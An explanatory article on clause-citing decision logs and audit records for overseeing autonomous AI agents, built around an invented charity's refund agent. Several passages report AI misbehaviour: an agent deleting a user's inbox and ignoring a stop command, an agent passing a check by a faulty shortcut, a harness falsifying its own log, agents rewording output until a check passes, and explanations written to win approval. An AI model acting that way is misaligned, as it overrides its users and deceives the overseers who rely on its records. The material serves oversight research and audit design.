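# Decision logs that cite clauses of an approved text, for reviewing autonomous AI agents

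## What is a decision log that cites clauses, and what problem does it address?

A decision log records an AI agent's decisions in order, with one entry for each, including decisions not to act. When the log cites clauses, each entry also names the written rule the agent relied on. These rules are the numbered clauses of an approved text, which a person has accepted and which should govern what the agent does. A reviewer can check whether a decision agrees with its clause, and amend the clause if its wording is at fault. Such logs are proposed because agents make more decisions than a person can approve one by one, many of them while that person is asleep.

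### Why approval before each action breaks down

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. For example, an agent can pay a refund, whereas a chatbot can only draft a reply about it. An agent also decides which steps to take. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents therefore hand over not only action but also discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow.

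An agent acts unattended when nobody follows its steps or stands by to answer its questions. For example, research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, run through the night and engineers review the finished code changes by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The older safeguard is to prompt a person for approval before every consequential action. If that person is asleep, the agent either waits at the first prompt until morning or proceeds without an answer. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users of its coding agent could not start a large task and walk away under that setting.

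Even people who are awake to approve an agent's actions can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence because most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own replacement feature, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code. An independent survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues,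 2026), also found signs of fatigue, though it relied on self-report. In that survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful with these prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

Even an attentive approver may lack the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to pay a refund may not show when the goods arrived.

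Software can take over part of this work. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and since August 2026 it has replaced prompts by default for many Claude Code users. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. But before software can determine whether a small refund falls within an organisation's rules, somebody at the organisation has to supply those rules.

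### An invented example

In an invented example, a charity runs an agent that handles refunds, purchases and email. The agent makes 200 decisions a night under an approved text of twelve clauses. Clause 4 allows refunds up to 100 euros "within 30 days". Clause 7 requires the agent to ask a person before personal data leaves the charity. Clause 9 forbids commitments that the charity cannot undo.

In decision 117, a buyer asks for a refund of 90 euros, 31 days after ordering and 26 days after delivery. The agent grants the refund and cites clause 4.

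The amount is within the limit, but clause 4 does not specify when the 30 days begin. The request is a day late if they run from the order but has four days to spare if they run from delivery. The agent acted on one reading, perhaps without recognizing that there were two, and the money left the account overnight.

### Four records that are easy to confuse

An organisation might check any of four records in the morning to learn about decision 117, and people often call all of them "the log".

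| Record | What it is | What it might hold for decision 117 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A record of what happened, when, and through which account | Refund of 90 euros paid, with order number and time |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote while working towards the decision | A passage that compares dates, possibly only one of the two |
| Later explanation | An answer the model composes when somebody asks afterwards | "The request came within the refund period" |
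| Clause citation | The part of the log entry that names the clause and the version of the text relied on | Clause 4, with the version in force that night |

Even a completely accurate activity log can leave the reviewer's question unanswered. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened, when and who did it, from a decision trail, which adds the evidence available, the rule or policy that applied and who owned the decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise treats establishing what happened and being able to determine compliance as separate dimensions of auditability.

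Reasoning traces come closer to the decision, and 67% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues check the trace, log or trajectory of an agent's work. But the length of these records makes them hard to review. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The raw log ran to 7,230 words. The charity's decisions are simpler, but there are 200 of them every night.

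Explanations that an agent gives after acting can mislead because they are short and readable. Passi and Singh consider an agent's own account of why it acted a poor substitute for an auditable record, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) attributes the problem to the purpose of an explanation, which may be to inform the listener or only to win approval while appearing informative. A reader cannot tell from a sentence such as "The request came within the refund period" which purpose it serves. Lumbroso proposes recording with every consequential choice the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, in a form that a third party can test.

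A clause citation partly meets that demand because it directs the reader to a text outside the agent. If clause 4 governed decision 117, a request for 140 euros should have failed, and anybody can look for such a request in the log. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives a working example. A forecasting agent in a business workflow needs to fetch a shop's sales data, and the system retrieves rules R1, R2 and R5. The agent reasons that the action only reads data and so satisfies R5, and it proceeds. The log entry keeps the rules, the reasoning and the outcome together. The example also shows how easily the rules retrieved can be confused with the rules used in the reasoning, since the system retrieved three and the published account of the reasoning names only one.

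A reviewer cannot tell whether decision 117 was right from a citation of "Clause 4" alone. The entry must also include both dates, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that a checkable claim must name its policy, its scope, its records and who writes them. A citation also doesn't prove that the agent acted because of the clause. Lumbroso expressly does not claim to recover what an agent "really" computed, and asks only whether the record predicts what the agent does.

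### The loop, and what each step takes for granted

The log is one part of a cycle with five steps. Each rests on an assumption that can fail while the others hold.

1. A person approves the text. The assumption is that people can state in advance what they want, in words that different readers would apply in the same way.
2. The agent decides and cites a clause. For the citation to be worth reading, the decision must in fact have depended on that clause. Every decision must also leave an entry, and the entries must stay as they were first written.
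3. A digest, which is a short report drawn from the log, reaches the person in the morning. It has to include the decisions that matter, and whoever relies on it trusts that the rest were harmless.
4. The person checks decisions against clauses. This takes time and some knowledge of the work, as well as the capacity to notice a wrong decision when a plausible citation stands beside it.
5. The person amends the text. The final assumption is that the agent will behave differently under the new wording.

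Decision 117 shows what the loop could achieve if all five held. The digest includes the refund, and the manager sees that clause 4 can be read two ways. If she meant 30 days from delivery, she writes that into the clause, the refund stands, and the next late-delivered order is treated the same way. If she meant 30 days from the order, the 90 euros are probably gone, but amending the clause rules out a repeat. Either way, she has closed a policy gap, a difference between what the approved text says and what its owner wants, for every later case of the kind. The benefit is lost if the digest leaves out decision 117. It is also lost if the agent paid for a reason unrelated to clause 4, because rewriting the clause would then change nothing.

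Existing evidence suggests that the first step should not be taken for granted. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's approval.

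Most people who could have settled matters in advance declined to, which is a warning for anyone who plans to govern an agent by a text. The finding only partly applies to night work, because a sleeping manager cannot approve a request without scrutiny. A clause like the invented clause 7 therefore holds the action until morning, if the agent obeys it. It may not. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

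Anthropic's usage figures are weak evidence on the other side. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so people seem more willing to object to a written plan than to one command. However, each plan covers a single task the user has just described, and users may reject it because they changed their minds as easily as because they found a fault.

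### The case for judging outcomes instead

Some practitioners would review individual decisions only when something has gone wrong, or not at all. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology chief at the network vendor Extreme Networks argues that people should evaluate outcomes, check that the system stayed within its boundaries, and give feedback that improves it. The executive argues that reviewing every action creates no real accountability and loses the benefit of autonomy.

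Anthropic reaches a similar position from usage data. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving steps to watching and stepping in, and advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

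The argument also counts against a clause-citing log. At one minute per entry, the charity's 200 decisions would take three hours and twenty minutes to read every morning. A manager who tried it would soon be skimming, and the log would cause the same approval fatigue as the prompts. The proposal is therefore workable only if most entries can go unread.

But people can watch an agent and step in only while they are awake. Anthropic also notes that its evidence comes overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test a result before releasing it, and that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. An agent can also reach a result that looks right by a faulty method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, a benchmark task asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent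 the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and would have passed a check of the output alone. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the laboratory's team found the shortcut only when it went back over the agent's steps. In a similar hypothetical from the TechRadar article, an agent repairs a network fault at 4 a.m., the morning reviewer sees a stable network and moves on, and nobody learns that the agent made three other changes along the way. The article therefore recommends that every decision leave a trail that includes the reasoning, even if people seldom read it.

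Setting limits and judging results would protect the invented charity against many errors. A cap on refunds limits the loss from each one, and a jump in the monthly total would expose an agent that paid out too freely. Neither would reveal that the agent counts the 30 days from delivery when the manager meant from the order. Each such refund is small, the buyer has no reason to complain, and the total looks ordinary. If the agent turns down a refund that the manager would have granted, there is no payment to notice, and unless the buyer complains, the only trace is the log entry for the decision not to act.

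## What must the record contain, and who must write it?

What the invented charity's manager can establish from a log entry in the morning depends on which fields it contains and who wrote them. The writer matters because an entry that comes only from the agent's own software can be false or incomplete without appearing to be.

### Five conditions for checking a decision

*Auditable Agents* starts from the finding an auditor wants to reach and works back to the record that could support it. The finding has five parts:

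V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is the verdict under a stated policy, r is the responsible person or component, and σ is whatever protects the record against later changes. Each part needs its own evidence, and a system can supply four of them without the fifth.

An auditor must be able to reconstruct the action from the log. A log may contain a line for every database call but omit the query and the data that came back. *Auditable Agents* therefore measures two things: the share of relevant actions that have any entry, and the share of necessary fields that those entries contain. If the charity's agent logged only "refund paid" for each refund, it would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second.

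The context c includes retries, fallbacks, handovers and approvals. Suppose an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the sent email, a reviewer cannot tell this case from one where the first draft passed, or one where the agent kept rewording the email until the check let it through. Gaps in the log are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might separate these two cases, but *Auditable Agents* treats this as an open problem.

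Responsibility often runs through a chain. One agent may pass a task to another, which picks a piece of third-party software, which calls an outside service. If the log contains only the last call, the auditor can see who executed the action but not who started it. The remaining conditions are that the verdict ν can be worked out from the record and that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. All the other conditions depend on this last one.

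The framework is a useful checklist, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes with no proof that five conditions are enough and no guidance on how much coverage a given organisation needs. It had not yet been used for a complete audit of a deployed system, and its supporting measurements come from its authors' own tools. One of those measurements, a scan that found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, provides little direct evidence about the quality of logs.

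### How one missing field disables a rule

A decision may comply with a clause, violate it, or leave too little in the record to tell. *Auditable Agents* formally states what the record must contain for an auditor to decide. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let R be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all entries bearing on that rule. The rule is decidable from the record only if F ⊆ R, meaning that every required field is recoverable. If even one required field appears in no entry, the verdict is "undecidable", whatever else the log contains.

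The proof takes two lines because the result follows almost directly from the definition. The result matters in practice because software writes every entry to the same format. An omission in the format recurs in every entry, so it disables the rule for every decision the rule covers.

To check a refund against clause 4, with its limits of 100 euros and 30 days, the manager needs the amount, the date the 30 days began and the date the buyer asked for the refund. If the log format has no field for the date of the request, she can't check any refund against the 30-day limit, however many entries she reads. She can't use the time of the log entry instead, because the agent may handle a request hours or days after it arrives.

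A summary statistic could hide this. *Auditable Agents* proposes reporting the share of rules that are decidable from the record. If the charity could check all eleven of its other clauses, that share would be 11 out of 12, or about 92%, even though it couldn't check any refund decisions. The charity would learn more from the share of decisions it can check.

The definition is also stricter than a reviewer needs it to be. A refund of 140 euros breaks clause 4 whatever the dates were, so she can find that violation in a record with no dates. A missing field is more likely to prevent a finding of compliance, which requires every condition to hold, than a finding of violation, which requires only one failed condition.

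Nobody can restore the missing date afterwards if it left no trace, but other parts of the record can be partly reconstructed. *Auditable Agents* reports on a method that embeds a statistical signal in the words each agent generates, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly, but this fell to between 21% and 25% when all agent identifiers were removed. The method can help assign responsibility for a text, but it cannot check a policy or supply a date.

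### A full entry for decision 117

The table shows an entry that would let the manager check decision 117. All details are invented. For each field, the right-hand column lists a party, other than the agent, that could confirm it.

| Field | Entry for decision 117 (invented) | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Decision 117, 5 September 2026, 02:14 | Nobody, unless another system also logs the time |
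| Facts seen | Ordered 4 August; delivered 9 August; refund requested 4 September; price 90 euros; no earlier refund on this order | The shop, the carrier and the mailbox |
| Action and arguments | Pay refund; 90 euros; order number; original payment account | The bank |
| Clause and text version | Clause 4, version 3; 30 days counted from delivery | The manager's copy of version 3 confirms the wording, but nobody can confirm the agent's reading |
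| Rejected options | Refuse as one day late, counting from the order; hold the request for the manager | Nobody |
| Attempts and outcome | First payment call timed out; second call succeeded at 02:15; one payment made | The payment service and the bank |
| Approver | None for this payment; the manager approved version 3 of the text | The system in which she approved it |
| Responsible chain | Manager, agent and its software version, payment tool, payment service | Partly the payment service |

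The manager can't check the refund against the time limit in clause 4 unless the entry gives the date of the request. If she meant 30 days from delivery rather than 30 days from the order, she also needs the delivery date. The text doesn't say which she meant, so the entry needs both dates.

Even with this full entry, reviewers cannot reach a single verdict, because the refund complies with clause 4 on one reading and violates it on the other. More fields would not help, since the gap is in the approved text. The entry can still make the gap easy to find by stating which reading the agent applied. A manager who reads "30 days counted from delivery" can see that her clause needed interpreting. If the entry cited only "Clause 4", she would check the dates instead.

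Several fields matter mainly when something has changed or gone wrong. If the manager amends clause 4 on Friday, she can use the version number to check Thursday's refund against the wording that applied on Thursday. The timed-out call explains why the payment service may hold two requests for one refund, and if the bank statement shows a second debit, the entry is wrong. The approver field contains "none" because a blank could mean either that there was no approver or that the software failed to record an approval.

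The rejected options are the hardest part of the entry to verify. The manager can see from them that the agent's output mentioned the competing count from the order date, which would help her find the ambiguity. But no bank or carrier can confirm that the agent considered those options. Even if the entry is complete, the cited clause may not show why the agent acted.

### Rules that a machine can check and rules that need judgement

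The proposition about missing fields covers what *Auditable Agents* calls structural policies. These are rules that software can evaluate from recorded values, such as a rule that a certain tool may run only after a person has approved it. Clause 4 becomes structural once somebody specifies the starting date, because software can then subtract one date from another and compare two amounts.

Clause 9, which forbids commitments that the charity cannot undo, is different because a log may not settle whether an agent has broken it. An email telling a supplier "we look forward to working with you next year" might be a courtesy or might accept an offer. Even if the log holds the email, the offer and the earlier correspondence, a reader still has to judge which it is. *Auditable Agents* gives the similar example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, and leaves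 open which rules of this kind could ever be decided mechanically.

Software can only partly check compliance with clause 7, which requires the agent to ask a person before personal data leaves the charity. Once a file is labelled "personal data", software can check whether someone approved sending it before the agent did so. Deciding whether a free-text email contains personal data takes judgement, and the agent will often have made that judgement itself.

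The two kinds of rule therefore need different records. A structural clause needs a fixed list of values, and the charity can test in advance whether its log format includes them all. An entry for a clause that needs judgement has to preserve or point to the material itself, such as the full text of the email, because nobody can know beforehand which sentence will matter. Clauses 7 and 9, which need judgement, therefore take the most work to record and are the most likely to fill the log with confidential text.

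### What hash chains and signatures protect

An entry with all the right fields is worth little if somebody can change it later. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

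hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and hᵢ is the new hash. If somebody changes the amount in entry 117 from 90 euros to 60, the stored hash h₁₁₇ no longer matches the entry. If they replace it with a correct one, h₁₁₈ no longer matches, so they would have to replace all 84 hashes from entry 117 to entry 200.

Whoever controls the log can recompute those 84 hashes in a moment, so someone else must keep a copy of the last hash where that person can't change it. The charity could send each night's last hash, h₂₀₀, to its accountant. If someone later rewrote that night's log, its last hash would no longer match the accountant's copy.

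A digital signature adds evidence of who produced an entry. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. Even at the highest level, an intruder on the agent's server can sign a replacement log if the private key is stored there. A signature added hours or weeks later is no evidence that the text was unchanged before signing.

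Hashes and signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since they were written, but they don't establish its completeness, meaning that every decision in scope has an entry. If the software never writes an entry for decision 117, the entry for the next decision will follow entry 116 and may even be numbered 117, and every hash and signature will still verify.

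*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions, a and b, and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action, c, but does not log it. The signed logs are identical, so a checking procedure that reads only the log must return the same answer in both cases. It therefore cannot safely confirm that all actions were permitted. Better cryptography on the same log would not help distinguish the two histories.

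### When the agent's software is the only writer

The software around an agent's model, usually called the harness, calls tools for the model and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. A language model read the frameworks' code and had to quote the file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

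They then tested what a hash chain adds. They modified one harness to falsify its own record while running, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because the harness computed the hashes over text that was already false.

Omissions also occurred without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Across 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A charity could easily be using software without this problem, but it could not confirm that from the log.

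Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one well-disguised change to each copy. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

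Adding a second writer worked. The researchers kept a separate ledger at the two points the harness could not avoid: its traffic with the model, and the processes and files it touched. Software then compared the ledger with the log, treating items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions or changes. On records from a third vendor's model, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

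The result is strong for the setting tested, which was coding tasks of at most seven minutes with an honest operator running the ledger. The comparison rules also needed tuning. On an earlier set, they flagged 37 of 115 clean records, and only one after the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless text. A ledger of model traffic can show only that the model wrote a sentence, not that the sentence was true.

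### Three writers for one email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses a made-up teaching case to show how separate records combine. No agent was run to produce it. In the case, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The statement can't be checked in that form because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. The rewritten claim is that in March 2026, every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

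The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery and computes the hash of each attachment itself. An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim about a whole month. The claim is contradicted if any authenticated email broke the policy, and supported if the records cover every email and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

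| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the settings: the agent may email any domain, with an approval step switched on | Undecidable for March, since settings show what an agent could do |
| B | All three logs, which agree on recipient and attachment; the server logged the approval four seconds before delivery | This email complies; the other March emails still need matching |
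| C | A confirmation in the agent's own chat window and a delivery at the gateway, but no grant in the server's complete log | This email violates P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An agent entry with no grant reference; a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed, hash-chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

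State C depends on who recorded the approval. The agent's interface had logged that a user confirmed the email, and a reviewer reading only the agent's log would probably have accepted that entry. P-7 requires a grant from a system the agent does not control. The charity's clause 7 raises the same issue. If the agent writes "manager agreed" before sending personal data, the entry is evidence only of what the agent's software wrote. The manager's agreement needs a separate record that names the recipient and the file.

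In state D, the grant's absence from the surviving records does not show that it never existed, so the auditor cannot conclude that there was a violation. The lost log is itself a fault, which the auditor should report separately.

The case also shows why confirming good conduct is harder than exposing bad conduct. In State C, one email disproves the March claim, provided the server's log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery at the gateway with a grant and be sure that no email could bypass the gateway. The proofs also depend on the independent records being accurate and on the agent being unable to alter them. The second condition may fail in a small charity, where one administrator account may open all three systems.

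The charity's bank already keeps a second record of refunds. Matching the bank statement against the log would expose a payment without an entry, or an entry without a payment. Refusals are harder to check because they don't appear on the bank statement. For those, the charity could compare the log with the refund requests in its mailbox. Every request should lead to an entry, and a request without one suggests that the log left out a decision. The mail provider, or anyone other than the agent, would need to keep the list of incoming requests, since an agent that can delete mail could delete a request as well as omit its log entry.

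### The cost of recording before the action

A log is more likely to be complete if the software writes each entry before the action takes effect. If an agent makes a payment first and crashes before logging it, the payment has no entry. Recording first slows the agent, and *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measures the delay.

The Aegis system intercepts each tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. It extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of attack and passes it to a policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies machine-readable rules and returns allow, block or ask. Aegis then stores the decision in a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. One call in twenty took longer than 14.7 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took longer than 23.1. A language model commonly takes between one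 and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters. If each of the charity's 200 decisions involved ten tool calls, the median delay would add about 17 seconds a night.

In the same test, Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing the word OR, which also occurs in a common attack. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers compiled from documented techniques.

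These figures show that recording before execution is feasible, but little else. The test ran on a local installation, where calls do not cross a slow network. With only six errors, the true rate for similar traffic could be half or double the reported one. More importantly, the errors came from patterns for detecting database attacks, so they don't show how often software would wrongly stop a refund under clause 4. The attack set contained known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues concede that their rules may miss new ones.

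Aegis also assumes that its own components can be trusted, and it does not detect calls that bypass them. If an agent reached the bank through another program, Aegis would not log the call, so the charity would still need the bank statement. When Aegis refers a call to a person, the agent waits at most five minutes, which is too short if the person is asleep.

Completeness under failure is harder to measure than speed. *Mandato* (2026) describes a planned test in which evaluators restart the recording software or cut off its decision service mid-operation, then compare the calls that reached the outside system with the entries in the log. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the system hash-chains a record of every decision. To keep the chain intact across a restart, it would have to save to disk at each decision, which takes roughly one millisecond.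 The designers put this off because it would reduce throughput. At the charity's volume, the saves would add about a fifth of a second a night.

### A ledger that only one component can write

Another approach is to design the system so that no change can occur without a ledger entry. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes such an architecture, in which agents may only propose changes. A central component, the meta-agent, tests each proposal against a list of rules, and only it can change the system's shared state or write to the ledger.

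In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One wants to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. The budget covers either amount alone, but if both agents act at once without seeing each other's plans, they overspend by 5,000. A meta-agent that considers the proposals one at a time approves the first and rejects the second.

Each decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the ledger. The entry reads "approved", "reject" or "escalate", and includes the reason if the meta-agent declines a proposal. No other step in the program adds an entry, and nothing removes or edits one. Sterling states this as a theorem about programs in a typed lambda calculus, a formal notation in which each part of a program has a type that limits what it can do. The theorem holds even if the agents hallucinate or behave maliciously.

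The meta-agent's rules are code that returns a definite answer, so whoever translated clause 4 would have to choose between order date and delivery date before the agent made any decision. The charity would benefit from settling this early, but the programmer might choose without asking the manager and get the policy wrong. Sterling expressly excludes this error from the proof, and the system will enforce a rule even if it misstates the real policy.

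The proof also assumes that the surrounding software works and records outside facts faithfully. If the carrier reports the wrong delivery date, the ledger will keep the error. An entry is created only when an agent makes a proposal. A refund request that an agent overlooks, or drops without proposing anything, is not recorded, so the guarantee does not cover every decision not to act. Finally, the proof assumes that when the meta-agent escalates a case to a person, all activity stops until that person decides. Taken literally, this assumption means that one doubtful refund at 1 a.m. would halt the charity's other work until morning.

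The proofs need an independent check. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains them. Sterling found errors in earlier versions but considers the current ones correct. Even a correct proof would apply only to the program as modelled. An outside auditor would still have to establish that the charity ran that program and that no payment could bypass it, so the auditor would still need the bank statement.

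### Storage, privacy and confidential data

Storage is the smallest burden. If an entry like the one for decision 117 takes up two kilobytes, the charity's log grows by 400 kilobytes a night, or about 146 megabytes a year. A second writer adds to this. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept for their third vendor's runs needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their entire file at every step and the researchers kept each copy. The charity's refund log would still fit on any laptop, but agents that process long documents would need far more space.

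Privacy is a more serious objection. The full entry links a buyer to an order, a payment account and perhaps a complaint. For clause 7, the log might contain the data that the clause protects, and a second writer would hold another copy. Sterling's ledger stores the new state of the whole system with every approval, and the proof does not cover the ledger's confidentiality. Anyone who steals such a log gets an organised record of the charity's affairs.

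*Auditable Agents* treats these as design problems and lists selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as remedies, but does not establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. The proposition about missing fields gives a starting point, since a field that no clause requires can be omitted. Clause 4, for example, requires two or three dates and an amount, but not the buyer's name. For the second writer, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can access the data and how long they are kept.

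With a hash, the mail gateway in the email case can prove that the agent sent the approved attachment without storing the attachment. However, a hash cannot show whether the file contained personal data, which the manager wants to know under clause 7. A plain hash also doesn't hide a value with few possibilities. Somebody could uncover a hashed delivery date by hashing every date in the year and comparing the results, unless the software added a secret random value before hashing.

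Deletion conflicts most directly with a permanent log. If the charity removes the buyer's data from entry 117, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. The charity can avoid this by putting only hashes of the sensitive fields into the chain and keeping the fields in a separate file that it can erase. After erasing them, it can still verify the chain, but nobody can read the delivery date. If the 30 days run from delivery, nobody can then reach a verdict on clause 4. The charity therefore has to decide in advance how long it wants to be able to check a refund, and keep the dates for that long.

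## How does a clause come to be attached to a decision?

A clause appears in a log entry only if some component puts it there. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes an audit-trail component that should record why an agent acted as well as what it did. The sample code stores the time, the session, the name of the function, the stage of the call and the text of any error, but it has no field for a rule. If the invented charity copied this code, the entry for decision 117 would not mention clause 4.

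The citation can come from the agent before it acts, from a second model that reviews the proposed action, from a policy engine that applies a coded version of the clause, or from a model that reads the record afterward. Any of them could write "clause 4" beside decision 117, but what the manager could conclude from it depends on which one wrote it.

### The agent names a clause before it acts

*Think Before You Act* builds the citation into the agent's instructions. As implemented, its loop has four steps:

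1. Software looks up the rules for this agent, this workflow and the present circumstances, and adds them to the model's prompt.
2. The model identifies the action it intends to take.
3. It reasons in writing about whether the rules permit that action.
4. It proceeds, changes the action and goes through the loop again, or hands the decision to a person.

The log then stores the agent's identifier, the intended action, the rules supplied, the reasoning, the outcome and the time. The agent should hand over any action that is forbidden, irreversible or not clearly permitted.

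The researchers tested the loop on agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies under seven rules. In one scenario, the purchasing agent proposes a $45,000 order. The software supplies four rules, and the model's reasoning relies on two of them: R1, which requires a person to confirm anything irreversible, and R3, which requires approval for orders above $10,000. The agent escalates. In another scenario, a manipulated request steers an agent towards a supplier outside the approved register. The agent cites R4, which forbids using such suppliers, and switches to the nearest verified one. The log keeps the abandoned plan beside the corrected one, which gives a reviewer some evidence that the rule made a difference, but there is no such evidence when an action passes at the first attempt.

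The evaluation is very small, with four scenarios from one workflow, each run ten times with varied wording. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a true error rate between about 1% and 17% would fit that result, which means between 3 and 33 errors a night at 200 decisions a night. The reported "escalation precision" of 100% means only that all 19 escalations were justified. Escalation was called for in 20 runs, and in one of them the agent failed to escalate the 45,000-dollar order.

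In both errors, the software supplied the right rules, and the model identified the conflict in its written reasoning but still reached the wrong conclusion. All 40 reasoning records were complete. A reviewer who checked only whether each entry cited a relevant rule would have missed both errors.

The list of supplied rules is also an unreliable guide. In the supplier scenario, it includes R6, which governs the purchasing agent, but omits R1, which should apply to every agent.

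With this method, "clause 4" beside decision 117 shows that the model had the clause in its prompt and recorded its number before paying. The manager can therefore rule out an explanation written after a complaint, but she would need a swap test to establish that the payment depended on the clause. The model should hold the refund for her if it detects that the 30 days could run from either date. If it uses only the delivery date, it will log a fluent calculation that gives 26 days and then pay the refund.

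### A second model reviews the proposed action

The charity could instead give the approved text and each proposed action to a separate model, which returns a decision and a reason before the action runs. Claude Code's automatic check also runs before the action, but it can cite a clause for a small refund only if the charity supplies one.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of freely downloadable models that can apply any written policy the user supplies. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take the policy and a piece of content, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. The user can rewrite the policy without retraining the models. OpenAI built them to classify messages and chats, so the charity would have to describe each refund in words, with the amount and the dates.

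OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* offers several output formats. The fullest contains a violation mark, a category, the numbers of the rules applied, a confidence level and a one- or two-sentence rationale. The model puts its longer reasoning in a separate channel. In a shorter format, the model names a rule only if the content breaks one, and otherwise leaves the field empty.

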